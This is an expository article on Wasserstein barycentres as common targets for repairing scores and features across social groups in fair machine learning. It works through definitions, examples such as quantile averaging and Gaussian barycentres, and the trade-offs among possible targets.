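# Wasserstein barycentres as fair targets for combining data from different groups

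## Groups, fairness criteria and the distance between distributions

A Wasserstein barycentre is an average of several probability distributions. Fair machine learning studies how to keep predictive models from disadvantaging particular social groups. Its practitioners use the barycentre as a common target, moving each group's data or predictions to it so that the result no longer shows which group a person came from. The construction comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

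A common target becomes necessary when one model has to serve groups whose data differ, as in motor insurance. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) analysed policies on which a man had an 8.94% chance of making a claim in a given year and a woman 8.20%. The overall chance was 8.67%, which is closer to the men's because pooling weights each sex by its number of policyholders, and nearly two thirds of them must have been men.

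The sensitive attribute S is the variable that records a person's group, here sex. The group-conditional distribution is the distribution of a quantity, such as a risk score, within one group. Pooling everyone's data without moving any point gives the mixture of these distributions. The quantity can also be a vector. For example, image and text models turn each input into a representation, a vector of several hundred numbers that simpler classifiers then use.

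The largest group dominates a pooled average. Suppose two groups have mean representations a and b and make up shares p and 1 − p of the data. The pooled mean is pa + (1 − p)b. Its distance from a is (1 − p) times the gap between a and b, and its distance from b is p times that gap. If the first group supplies 90% of the data, the pooled mean is nine times as far from the smaller group's mean as from the larger group's. Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation for any number of groups in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*.

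An average weighted towards the larger group does not always mean worse predictions for the smaller one. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight combinations of dataset and attribute. They measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of truly positive cases that a classifier labels positive. In most cases the gap hardly changed. It grew from 0.08 to 0.21 when they left women out of Adult, a dataset of US census incomes, but mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners had just as large an effect. The formula for the pooled mean suggests one reason, which is that the groups' shares make little difference when a and b are close.

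Pooling also leaves group membership predictable from the data. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained classifiers, called probes, to predict sensitive attributes from three image models' representations of chest X-rays. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the CheXpert dataset, the probes reached 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. Even DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, gave 0.98 for sex.

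Classifiers use this information. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, removed the directions for age and sex from the representations of six image models, and disease prediction got worse in all twelve settings tested. This drop in performance shrank to within the test's margin of error when sick patients were compared with healthy patients of the same age and, where numbers allowed, the same sex. So the classifiers had been using age and sex as stand-ins for disease, to the disadvantage of, for example, healthy old people.

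### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Whether predictions treat groups fairly depends on the criterion, and two criteria matter most here. Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, and Ŷ is the prediction.

Demographic parity holds when Ŷ is statistically independent of S. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, this means equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

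*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) relates the criterion to the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. Parity is stricter and requires equal rates. For a numerical score, independence means the whole distribution of scores is the same in every group, so any cut-off accepts the same share of each. Charpentier and colleagues call this strong demographic parity, and weak parity when only the averages are equal. An insurer could achieve weak parity by raising every woman's premium by about 6% and cutting every man's by 3%, even if the two distributions still differed in other ways.

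Equalized odds holds when Ŷ is independent of S among people with the same true outcome. In the yes-or-no case, the groups must have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, the share of truly negative cases that the classifier wrongly accepts. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because demographic parity permits a lender to accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. The table shows a made-up lender who does roughly that.

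| Group | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| B | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

Both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, so demographic parity holds. But a reliable borrower is certain to get a loan in group A and has a 40% chance in group B, while the false positive rates are 0% and 60%. Equalized odds fails because both the true positive rates and the false positive rates differ between the groups. This can happen without ill will when, as Hardt and colleagues note, the lender has little training data on group B and picks borrowers there more or less at random.

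Perfect predictions always satisfy equalized odds, but they violate demographic parity whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. Both criteria depend only on the joint distribution of S, Y and Ŷ, so an auditor can check them from records without inspecting the model. But Hardt and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can distinguish between certain situations that produce identical statistics through different causal routes, even when one seems intuitively fair and the other unfair.

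### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting S from the training data does not prevent unfairness when other features correlate with S. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose data include postal codes but not skin colour. The bank's system learns that people from one postal code often default, and if most residents there share an ethnic origin, the system in effect uses ethnicity.

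Something similar happened long before machine learning. In 1935 the US Federal Home Loan Bank Board began mapping the security of property investments in more than 200 cities, outlining the riskiest neighbourhoods in red. Charpentier and colleagues recount that sociologists in the 1970s noticed how many Black people lived in the red areas, where insurers did not want to offer cover. The houses there were often dilapidated. Such cases are hard because the same variable is both a legitimate measure of risk and a marker of race.

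The remaining features reveal more about the sensitive attribute in some datasets than in others. Ceccon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the attribute from the other features and obtained an AUC of 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.98 for ethnicity in a dataset on crime in US communities, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, a set of US employment records. Deleting the most revealing feature along with the sensitive attribute sharply reduced unfairness between married and unmarried people in Adult but did almost nothing in Folktables. It also discards any other useful information in that feature.

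In a representation, no single column holds the protected attribute, so deleting a column does not remove it. Askari and Golnari applied LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear classifier could use to predict an attribute, to the output of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model. The AUC of a linear probe for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994. To hide the attribute from every possible probe, a repair has to make the groups' whole distributions the same, which requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

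### The Wasserstein-2 distance

Take two distributions P and Q. A coupling of them is a joint distribution of pairs (U, V) in which U follows P and V follows Q. It amounts to a plan for moving mass, since it fixes how much of the mass at each point of P goes to each point of Q. The Wasserstein-2 distance W₂ comes from the plan with the smallest mean squared displacement:

W₂²(P, Q) = min E‖U − V‖², over all couplings of P and Q

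W₂ itself is the square root of this minimum. For distributions on a line, such as scores, the search over couplings is unnecessary. Let F⁻¹ be the quantile function of P, so that F⁻¹(0.9) is the score that 90% of the group do not exceed, and let G⁻¹ be that of Q. Then, as Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, state it,

W₂²(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt

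The best plan matches people of equal rank, so the median of one group goes to the median of the other, and the top decile to the top decile. For two samples of equal size, we sort both, pair their values in order, and average the squared differences.

Suppose one group has the scores {1, 4} and the other {2, 3}, each score with probability ½. For t below ½, the quantile functions equal 1 and 2, and for t above ½, they equal 4 and 3. The integral of their squared difference is ½(1 − 2)² + ½(4 − 3)² = 1, so W₂ = 1.

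The definition through couplings gives the same answer. Let q be the mass that goes from 1 to 2. The remaining ½ − q at 1 must go to 3, which forces ½ − q to go from 4 to 2 and q from 4 to 3. The mean squared displacement is

q·1 + (½ − q)·4 + (½ − q)·4 + q·1 = 4 − 6q

Since q can be at most ½, the minimum is 1, reached when 1 goes to 2 and 4 goes to 3. The crossed plan, 1 to 3 and 4 to 2, gives 4. Crossing always increases the sum of squares on a line. If a < b and c < d, sending a to d and b to c adds 2(b − a)(d − c) compared with sending a to c and b to d.

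Both groups in the example have a mean of 2.5, so weak parity holds. Yet a cut-off at 3.5 accepts half of the first group and nobody in the second. W₂ reflects differences in spread as well as in means, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. For scores, W₂ = 0 is therefore the same condition as strong demographic parity.

Other measures of difference are also zero only when two distributions are identical, but many of them ignore how far apart the values lie. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, equals 1 both for {1, 4} against {2, 3} and for {1, 4} against {1001, 1004}. W₂ is 1 for the first pair and 1000 for the second. W₂ is therefore useful when exact parity is too strict a requirement. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, set a tolerance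 and require only that the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' predictions stay below it.

### Transport maps

Unlike a coupling, which may split the mass at a point and send the parts to different places, a transport map T moves each point x of P to a single point T(x), so that the moved points follow Q. In the example, T(1) = 2 and T(4) = 3. On a line, if no single value of P has positive probability, the best map is T(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)), where F(x) is the share of P at or below x and G is the same function for Q. The map takes a person's rank in their own group and returns the score at that rank in the other.

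A map that carries one group's distribution to another's does not always exist. If everyone in one group has the score 0 and the other group's scores are split between −1 and 1, no function can send 0 to both −1 and 1. This problem arises when scores have many ties, such as those of a small decision tree, and the usual solution is to break ties at random.

In several dimensions there are no ranks to match, but Brenier's theorem provides a substitute. If P has a density and both distributions have finite variance, exactly one transport map attains the minimum in W₂, up to a set of probability zero, and it is the gradient of a convex function. The best maps on a line are increasing functions, and *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) describes these gradients as their natural counterpart. On a line, W₂ is also just the root-mean-square distance between quantile functions, but *Computational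 Optimal Transport* (2018) stresses that nothing so simple holds in higher dimensions. Repairing a single score is therefore much easier than repairing a representation.

### Before, during and after training

Developers can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by using a transport map to move each group's features so that the groups' distributions coincide, a method known as repair in the fairness literature. In-processing adds a constraint or a penalty on differences between groups to the training. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's output, for example by applying a separate map to each group's scores.

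Repairing features gives a broader guarantee than post-processing. If the repaired features are independent of S, then so is any function of them, and every model that sees only those features satisfies demographic parity, including future models. Post-processing covers only the one score it adjusts, but it needs no retraining and works on a model whose internals are inaccessible. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that in-processing typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness. This does not hold in every case, since for squared error under demographic parity, Le Gouic and colleagues obtain the best possible fair predictor by post-processing the best unconstrained one.

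Applying a group-specific map, whether to features or to scores, requires knowing each person's group, for new applicants as well as for the training data. Some critics regard any such use of S as discrimination in itself. In response, Charpentier and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun, who argued in 1978 that getting beyond racism requires first taking account of race.

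## What a barycentre of group distributions is

Take points x₁, …, x_k and positive weights λ₁, …, λ_k that sum to 1. Their weighted average x̄ = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_kx_k is also the solution of a least-squares problem, because for any candidate y

Σ λᵢ‖xᵢ − y‖² = Σ λᵢ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² + ‖x̄ − y‖²

and the last term is zero only at y = x̄. This second description needs nothing but a distance, so it carries over to objects that we cannot simply add up. Agueh and Carlier (2010), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, replaced the points with distributions P₁, …, P_k and the ordinary distance with W₂. A Wasserstein barycentre is a distribution Q that minimises

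Σ λᵢ W₂²(Pᵢ, Q)

In fair machine learning, Pᵢ is the group-conditional distribution of group i. The weights are usually equal or set to the groups' shares of the data, and a larger weight draws the barycentre closer to that group's distribution. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, compare the barycentre to the average of a set of points, except that each point is a whole distribution.

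A barycentre exists whenever the groups' distributions have finite variance. Agueh and Carlier prove that it is also unique if at least one of those distributions gives zero probability to every set of lower dimension than the space, such as a curve in the plane. Any distribution with a density meets this condition, but a finite sample does not. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) notes that a barycentre computed from samples need not be unique.

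### Averaging quantiles

For scores on a line, we can use the quantile formula for W₂². If q is the quantile function of the candidate Q, the quantity to minimise is

∫₀¹ Σ λᵢ (Fᵢ⁻¹(t) − q(t))² dt

At each t, this is the least-squares problem for ordinary numbers, and its solution is their weighted average:

q(t) = Σ λᵢ Fᵢ⁻¹(t)

Quantile functions never decrease, so their weighted average q never decreases either and is the quantile function of a distribution. The median of the barycentre is the weighted average of the groups' medians, and the same is true of every other percentile. On a line, the barycentre is always unique, even for samples, because the least-squares problem at each t has only one solution.

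Suppose that group A makes up 70% of the data and has normally distributed scores with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Group B makes up the other 30%, with mean 40 and standard deviation 5. If z is the t-quantile of the standard normal distribution, the groups' t-quantiles are 50 + 10z and 40 + 5z. With the shares as weights, the barycentre has the t-quantile

0.7(50 + 10z) + 0.3(40 + 5z) = 47 + 8.5z

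so it is normal with mean 47 and standard deviation 8.5.

The formula also gives each person's new score. A score x in group i moves to the barycentre's score at the same rank, Σⱼ λⱼFⱼ⁻¹(Fᵢ(x)). In the example, a score x in group A becomes 47 + 0.85(x − 50), and a score x in group B becomes 47 + 1.7(x − 40). A person in A with 60 and a person in B with 45 are both one standard deviation above their group's mean, so both get 55.5.

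*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) explains the same map in terms of salaries. To adjust a candidate's predicted market salary, the method finds the candidate with the same rank in the other group and takes the weighted average of the two salaries. Both candidates receive that amount. The order within each group stays the same, and only comparisons across groups change.

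### Matching one point from each group

Vectors have no ranks, so the quantile formula stops at one dimension. Agueh and Carlier give an equivalent description that works in any number of dimensions. Take one point from each group to form a match (x₁, …, x_k), and let b = Σ λᵢxᵢ be the weighted average of the match. A matching rule is a joint distribution of the k points in which each xᵢ follows Pᵢ, so it extends the idea of a coupling from two groups to many. The multi-marginal transport problem asks for the rule that minimises the expected value of

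Σ λᵢ‖xᵢ − b‖²

The distribution of b under the best rule is a barycentre.

To see why, suppose we start with any matching rule and move every point to the average b of its match. This carries group i to the distribution of b with mean squared displacement E‖xᵢ − b‖², which is at least W₂² between the two distributions. The distribution of b is therefore a target whose objective value is no larger than the rule's. Conversely, suppose we start with any target Q and the optimal plan from each group to Q. We draw a point y from Q and then, from each group, one of the points that the plan sends to y. These points form a match, and by the least-squares property their average b fits them at least as well as y does. This gives a matching rule whose objective value is no larger than the target's, so the two problems have the same minimum.

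Agueh and Carlier prove this for distributions that give no probability to lower-dimensional sets. *On the closure under barycenters of location-scatter families with a normalized generator* (Aldrigo, 2026) states the result for all distributions with finite variance, including samples.

If we expand the squares, the cost of a match becomes Σ λᵢλⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of groups, so the best rule matches points that are as close together as possible. On a line, as Le Gouic and colleagues note, these are the points of equal rank. We draw a single number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and match F₁⁻¹(U), …, F_k⁻¹(U). For two groups with weights λ and 1 − λ, the minimum cost is λ(1 − λ)W₂². In the A/B example, the means differ by 10 and the standard deviations by 5, so W₂² is 10² + 5² = 125 and the minimum cost is 0.7 × 0.3 × 125 = 26.25.

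With two groups, the barycentre is easy to picture in any dimension. If T is the best transport map from A to B, each point x of A moves in a straight line towards T(x) and stops at 0.7x + 0.3T(x). With three or more groups on a line, we can take the best map from any one group to each of the others and average the destinations. Theate starting group does not matter, because following one increasing map with another gives a third increasing map. In several dimensions, the best maps are gradients of convex functions, and following one with another need not give such a gradient. As Agueh and Carlier explain, the matches then depend on all the groups and weights together, and averaging the pairwise maps generally gives a different distribution for each starting group.

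For samples, the number of possible matches grows quickly. Samples of 700 and 300 people, for example, allow 210,000 pairs. But *Discrete Wasserstein Barycenters* (2015) proves that there is always a barycentre that uses at most as many matches as the total number of sample points, minus the number of groups, plus one, which is 999 in this example.

The matching description implies that the barycentre's mean is the weighted mean of the group means, since the expected value of b is Σ λᵢE(xᵢ). If every group is a point mass, there is only one possible match, and the barycentre is a point mass at the weighted average. Averaging the group means therefore gives the barycentre of the groups after each is shrunk to its mean, which contains no information about how the groups spread around their means. Aldrigo proves that shifting the groups shifts the barycentre by the weighted average of the shifts,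 without changing its shape. We can therefore centre every group at zero, find the barycentre of the centred groups, and add back the weighted mean of the original group means.

### Averaging positions and averaging densities

The mixture is also a weighted average of the groups, and it solves a least-squares problem of the same form. If fᵢ is the density of group i, the mixture's density Σ λᵢfᵢ is the function f that minimises Σ λᵢ∫(fᵢ(x) − f(x))² dx, by the same argument as for quantiles. But the mixture averages how common each score is in the groups, while the barycentre averages the groups' scores at each rank. Forecasters choose between the same two methods when they combine several probability forecasts into one. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls them vertical and horizontal averaging respectively, after the direction of averaging in a plot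 of the cumulative distribution functions.

In the A/B example the two averages compare as follows.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 10 | 37.2 | 50 | 62.8 |
| Group B | 40 | 5 | 33.6 | 40 | 46.4 |
| Barycentre | 47 | 8.5 | 36.1 | 47 | 57.9 |
| Mixture | 47 | 9.9 | 35.2 | 45.8 | 60.7 |

The mixture has the same mean as the barycentre but is not normal. Its density peaks near 42, where many members of B are, and its long right tail consists almost entirely of members of A. Because pooling does not change anyone's value, a cut-off at 55 accepts about 31% of A and 0.1% of B. Once both groups have moved to the barycentre, the same cut-off accepts 17% of each.

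The mixture and the quantile average differ more in shape when the groups are further apart. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares them for two normal distributions with means 1 and 3 and standard deviations 0.25 and 0.5. The mixture has two humps, and as the weights change, one shrinks and the other grows. The quantile average has a single hump that moves from 1 to 3. At equal weights this hump is centred on 2, where the mixture has almost no mass.

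The barycentre is also narrower than the mixture, and we can say by exactly how much. Let m be their common mean. For every match,

Σ λᵢ‖xᵢ − m‖² = ‖b − m‖² + Σ λᵢ‖xᵢ − b‖²

Averaged over all matches, the left side is the variance of the mixture. The first term on the right is the variance of the barycentre, and the second is the minimum transport cost. In the example, 98.5 = 72.25 + 26.25. The two variances are equal only if the cost is zero, which means all groups already have the same distribution. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes the corresponding inequality for forecasts, and *Forecast combinations* (2022) attributes the mixture's extra spread to disagreement about the mean. In the example, the difference between the groups' means accounts for most of the gap, 0.21 × 10² = 21, and the difference between their standard deviations accounts for the other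 0.21 × 5² = 5.25.

### Normal distributions in several dimensions

Suppose each group's features follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean mᵢ and an invertible covariance matrix Cᵢ. Agueh and Carlier prove that the barycentre is again normal. Its mean is Σ λᵢmᵢ, and its covariance C is the only positive definite matrix that satisfies

C = Σ λᵢ (C^½ Cᵢ C^½)^½

where the power ½ denotes the symmetric matrix square root. This is a fixed-point equation, since C appears on both sides. In one dimension it reduces to c² = Σ λᵢ c cᵢ for the standard deviations, which gives c = Σ λᵢcᵢ and, in the A/B example, 8.5 again.

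Agueh and Carlier prove that a solution exists by applying Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a bounded set of matrices that the right-hand side maps into itself. They then show that the equation is equivalent to Σ λᵢTᵢ = I, where Tᵢ is the best linear map from the barycentre to group i. This means that every point of the barycentre is the weighted average of the points it is matched to in the groups. According to *Adapted Wasserstein Barycenters of Gaussian Processes* (2026), the solution is unique if at least one Cᵢ is positive definite.

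When the covariance matrices share the same principal axes, the barycentre's standard deviation along each axis is the average of the groups' standard deviations. Take two groups of equal weight and two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The features have correlation 0.8 in the first group and −0.8 in the second. Along the two diagonals, the first group has standard deviations √1.8 and √0.2, and the second has √0.2 and √1.8. The barycentre has their average, about 0.894, in both directions, so its features are uncorrelated with variance 0.8. Repairing the features one at a time would change nothing, because each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, and the correlation between the features would still distinguish the groups.

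For groups whose principal axes differ there is usually no such shortcut, but *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (2015) provides an iterative method that converges to C. The paper also considers the family of all distributions obtained by stretching a given distribution with a positive definite symmetric matrix and shifting it. The given distribution can be any that has a density, mean zero and the identity as covariance. The paper claims, and several later papers cite the claim, that the barycentre of members of such a family always belongs to the family, as it does for normal distributions.

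Aldrigo showed in 2026 that this is false. The counterexample starts from three points in the plane with masses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and stretches them in two different ways. The best plan between the two stretched versions splits the heaviest point, so their barycentre has four points, and no linear map can turn three points into four. The claim also fails for distributions with densities, obtained by replacing the points with small enough discs.

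Aldrigo also proves that the claim holds if the starting distribution looks the same from every direction, as the standard normal does. On a line, it holds for any starting distribution, by the quantile formula. But real features in several dimensions are rarely so symmetric, so the normal formula may only approximate their barycentre, even if every group has the same underlying shape.

### Groups with separate clusters

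Every point of a barycentre is a weighted average of one point from each group. This is harmless when each group forms a single cluster, but it becomes a problem when the data fall into clusters whose sizes differ between groups. Suppose 60% of group A score near 20 and 40% near 80, while 40% of group B score near 20 and 60% near 80. If we match people by rank, the bottom 40% of both groups are near 20 and the top 40% are near 80, but the middle fifth is near 20 in A and near 80 in B. With weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, everyone in the middle fifth moves to about 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38, although neither group had scores near 38.

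Demographic parity still holds, since both groups now have the same distribution. But a third of B's high scorers have fallen from about 80 to 38, and a third of A's low scorers have risen from about 20 to 38. If the clusters are people who default and people who repay, a score of 38 is typical of neither. The mixture would put nobody at 38, but it would leave the groups as different as before.

*Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance and barycenter for finitely supported measures* (Heinemann, Klatt and Munk, 2021) gives a larger example, using 100 generated images of nested ellipses in up to five clusters, with a random number of ellipses in each cluster. The Wasserstein barycentre of the images showed none of the cluster structure. A variant that can create and destroy mass for a fixed penalty, instead of moving all of it, recovered all five clusters. This variant is less suitable for repairing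 data about people, because anyone whose mass it destroys has no counterpart in the target.

In several dimensions, a barycentre can put mass where no group has data even when the clusters have equal sizes. Zhuang, Chen and Yang (2022), in *Wasserstein K-means for clustering probability distributions*, study groups like the following. The first group is split equally between (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the second between (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The best plan matches the two points on the right with each other and the two on the left with each other. At equal weights, the barycentre therefore lies at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), where neither group has anyone.

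Such a barycentre may not even be central. A third distribution, with half its mass at (2, 1) and half at (2, −1), has a squared W₂ distance of 8 to each of the two groups but 9 to their barycentre. This cannot happen with ordinary averages, since no point can be further from the average of several points than from every one of them. Zhuang and colleagues report that such configurations also occur in real data, citing their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

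The position of the barycentre can also be unstable. If the four points form a square, matching them along the horizontal sides moves them as far as matching them along the vertical sides, so there is more than one barycentre. One has its two points on the horizontal axis, and another has them on the vertical axis. If the shape becomes slightly wider than it is tall, only the first remains, and if it becomes slightly taller than it is wide, only the second does. Zhuang and colleagues point out that a small change in one group can therefore move the whole barycentre. Replacing the points with small discs would make the barycentre unique, because discs have densities, but a slight change in the proportions would still move it almost as far. Repairs fitted separately to two samples from the same population could then send the same person to quite different places.

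## Choosing a target that favours no group

Moving every group's scores to the same distribution achieves demographic parity, whatever that distribution is, because the scores no longer depend on the group. Even giving everyone the same score would satisfy parity, although a lender or a college could not then use the scores to choose between applicants. Choosing the barycentre as the target therefore needs a justification other than parity.

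The choice of target makes no difference to some decisions. Suppose a college admits the top fifth of applicants by repaired score. If each group's map is increasing, an applicant's repaired score depends only on their rank within their own group, so the college admits the top fifth of each group whichever common target it uses, provided the target produces no ties. The target matters when the outcome depends on the values of the scores, as in setting an insurance premium, approving loans by a fixed cut-off, or training another model with the score as a feature.

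### Other possible targets

The simplest option is to leave one group unchanged and move the others to its distribution. According to *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017), Dwork and colleagues chose the privileged group's distribution as their target in 2012. In the earlier example, groups A and B make up 70% and 30% of the data, and their scores are normally distributed with means of 50 and 40 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. If A's distribution is the target, A's scores don't change, and the mean squared displacement in B is 125.

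The mixture can also serve as a target if each person receives the mixture's score at their rank within their own group. This leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged, so a lender with a fixed cut-off accepts as many people as before, but now accepts the same share of each group. With a cut-off of 55, that share is 22%.

Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, take the median of the groups' scores at each rank. They prove that this distribution minimises the unweighted sum of Wasserstein-1 distances to the groups. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance, unsquared, that scores must move to turn one distribution into another. In their made-up example, women's SAT scores have mean 550 and standard deviation 100, and men's have mean 400 and standard deviation 50. The target lies halfway between, with mean 475 and standard deviation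 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get 625.

With two equally weighted groups, any value between their scores at a given rank is a median, and the midpoint gives the barycentre. The median and barycentre differ when the weights are unequal or there are more groups. Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, show that once a group has more than half the weight, the only median is that group's own distribution, so weighting A and B by population gives the distribution of A, the larger group.

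Take three groups of equal weight in which everyone scores 0, 1 and 10 respectively. The median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the last group scored 1000. Carlier and colleagues prove that, under uniform weights, at least half of the distributions have to change before the median can move arbitrarily far. This robustness helps when an outlying distribution comes from corrupted data. But if it belongs to a real minority, the target barely depends on how far away that minority is.

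For groups A and B, the targets compare as follows.

| Target | Mean squared displacement in A | Mean squared displacement in B | Average over everyone | Share of each group above 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's distribution | 0 | 125 | 37.5 | 31% |
| B's distribution | 125 | 0 | 87.5 | 0.1% |
| Mixture | 10.2 | 73.9 | 29.3 | 22% |
| Barycentre, population weights | 11.25 | 61.25 | 26.25 | 17% |
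| Barycentre, uniform weights | 31.25 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 9% |

### The argument for the barycentre

Zehlike and colleagues choose the barycentre because it does not impose the distribution of a privileged or majority group on the others, and because it is the closest distribution to all the groups' distributions in the least-squares sense.

The second reason depends on how we measure the harm of changing a score. If x is a raw score and Tᵢ is the map for group i, Zehlike and colleagues assume that the decision maker's utility is

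U = −½ Σ λᵢ E‖Tᵢ(x) − x‖²

where the weights are the groups' population shares. For any fixed target, the best transport maps give the highest utility, and what remains is the weighted sum of squared W₂ distances to the target. The barycentre minimises this sum by definition, so it is the best target.

They also prove a result about fairness between members of the same group. For each pair of members, they subtract the gap between the raw scores from the gap between the repaired scores, then average half the square of this difference over all pairs. This average equals the variance of the displacement within the group. In the example, it is 2.25 for A and 12.25 for B, or 5.25 when weighted by population. The barycentre gives the smallest possible weighted average. But adding 100 points to everyone's repaired score would not change these variances, so the result supports the barycentre's shape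 and not its position.

The best target depends on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the displacement. Zehlike and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a score loses usefulness faster the further it moves from the truth. If harm grew in proportion to the displacement instead, the best target would be the weighted median, which is the majority's own distribution. In the example, moving B to A displaces people by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for moving both groups to the population-weighted barycentre.

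The argument also depends on the raw scores being worth staying close to. Zehlike and colleagues accept them as the best baseline available in practice, but recommend discarding a model if bias has left its scores without meaningful information. Staying close to the raw score is easy to justify when it is the best unconstrained prediction, because Le Gouic and colleagues prove that the barycentre with population weights then also minimises prediction error under demographic parity. It is harder to justify when the scores partly reflect past discrimination.

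Weighting the barycentre by population only partly avoids imposing one group's distribution on the others. With two groups, each group moves a fraction of the distance between their distributions equal to the other group's population share. A minority of 1% therefore moves 99% of the way to the majority, which is almost the same as using the majority's distribution as the target.

### Moving part of the way

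Full repair changes some scores a lot, so Zehlike and colleagues add a parameter θ between 0 and 1. A raw score x becomes

(1 − θ)x + θTᵢ(x)

where Tᵢ is the best map from the person's group to the barycentre. They connect the two extremes with two views of the data, which they take from Friedler and colleagues. With θ = 0, the decision maker trusts the raw scores ("what you see is what you get"). With θ = 1, the decision maker assumes that all differences between groups come from bias or faulty measurement ("we're all equal").

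For scores on a line, partial repair shrinks the W₂ distance between two groups to 1 − θ times its original value, with a mean squared displacement θ² times that of full repair. Setting θ = ½ therefore halves the distance with a quarter of the mean squared displacement. Acceptance rates need not follow the same pattern. With θ = ½ in the A/B example, a cut-off at 55 accepts 24% of A and 4% of B. Satisfying the four-fifths rule at this cut-off requires a θ of about 0.92.

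Feldman and colleagues use the same interpolation towards their median distribution. They also propose a version that ranks the groups' scores at each percentile and moves a person partway through that ranking. This version assigns only scores that occur in the data, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group.

Zehlike and colleagues tested their method on 100,000 synthetic people in six equally large groups, three of which had low scores. They went down the ranking until a group's share of the people selected reached 80% of its share of the population. For the least disadvantaged of the three, this happened at rank 53,000 with θ = 0, at 46,000 with θ = ½ and at 5,000 with θ = 1. For the most disadvantaged, it happened at 95,000, 93,000 and 91,000. Exact parity would give every group its full share almost from the top, so the repair was far from complete for this last group.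 Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble with groups that are small or have little variance, and ties among the whole-number scores may also have contributed.

Ranking quality, measured with most weight on the top places, fell by at most 3.9% with θ = ½ and 10.1% with θ = 1. Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching*, found a similar trade-off on four real datasets. As the data moved gradually to a barycentre, the ratio of the groups' rates of positive predictions mostly approached 1, while accuracy fell. On the Adult dataset, moving the data all the way to the barycentre raised the ratio of women's rate to men's from 0.51 to 1.01 and reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 79.7%.

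No theorem determines the right θ. Zehlike and colleagues suggest a high value when the data are probably biased, and for decisions that shape people's future or concern basic needs, such as college admission, housing and health insurance. They suggest a lower value for decisions that mainly reward past performance. θ can also differ between groups, so a decision maker can correct more strongly for, say, black men if the bias against them is worse than against black people or men in general. But a high θ lowers the scores of a disadvantaged group that scores above the barycentre, so Zehlike and colleagues advise checking how each group performs in the raw scores before choosing θ.

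### What it means to ignore the group

A target can be neutral between groups in several senses. Moslemi and colleagues average the groups' mean representations with uniform weights. They describe the resulting target as "agnostic to group imbalance", meaning that it does not depend on the groups' sizes, and as "similarly distant from each subgroup". People may also call a target neutral because nobody can tell from the moved data who belongs to which group. Any common target, even the majority's own distribution, has this property if every group's moved data match it exactly.

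In the A/B example, the population-weighted barycentre depends on the groups' sizes and lies closer to A, at a squared distance of 11.25, than to B, at 61.25. With uniform weights, the barycentre has mean 45 and standard deviation 7.5. It no longer depends on the groups' sizes and lies at a squared distance of 31.25 from each group, but the population-weighted average squared distance rises from 26.25 to 31.25.

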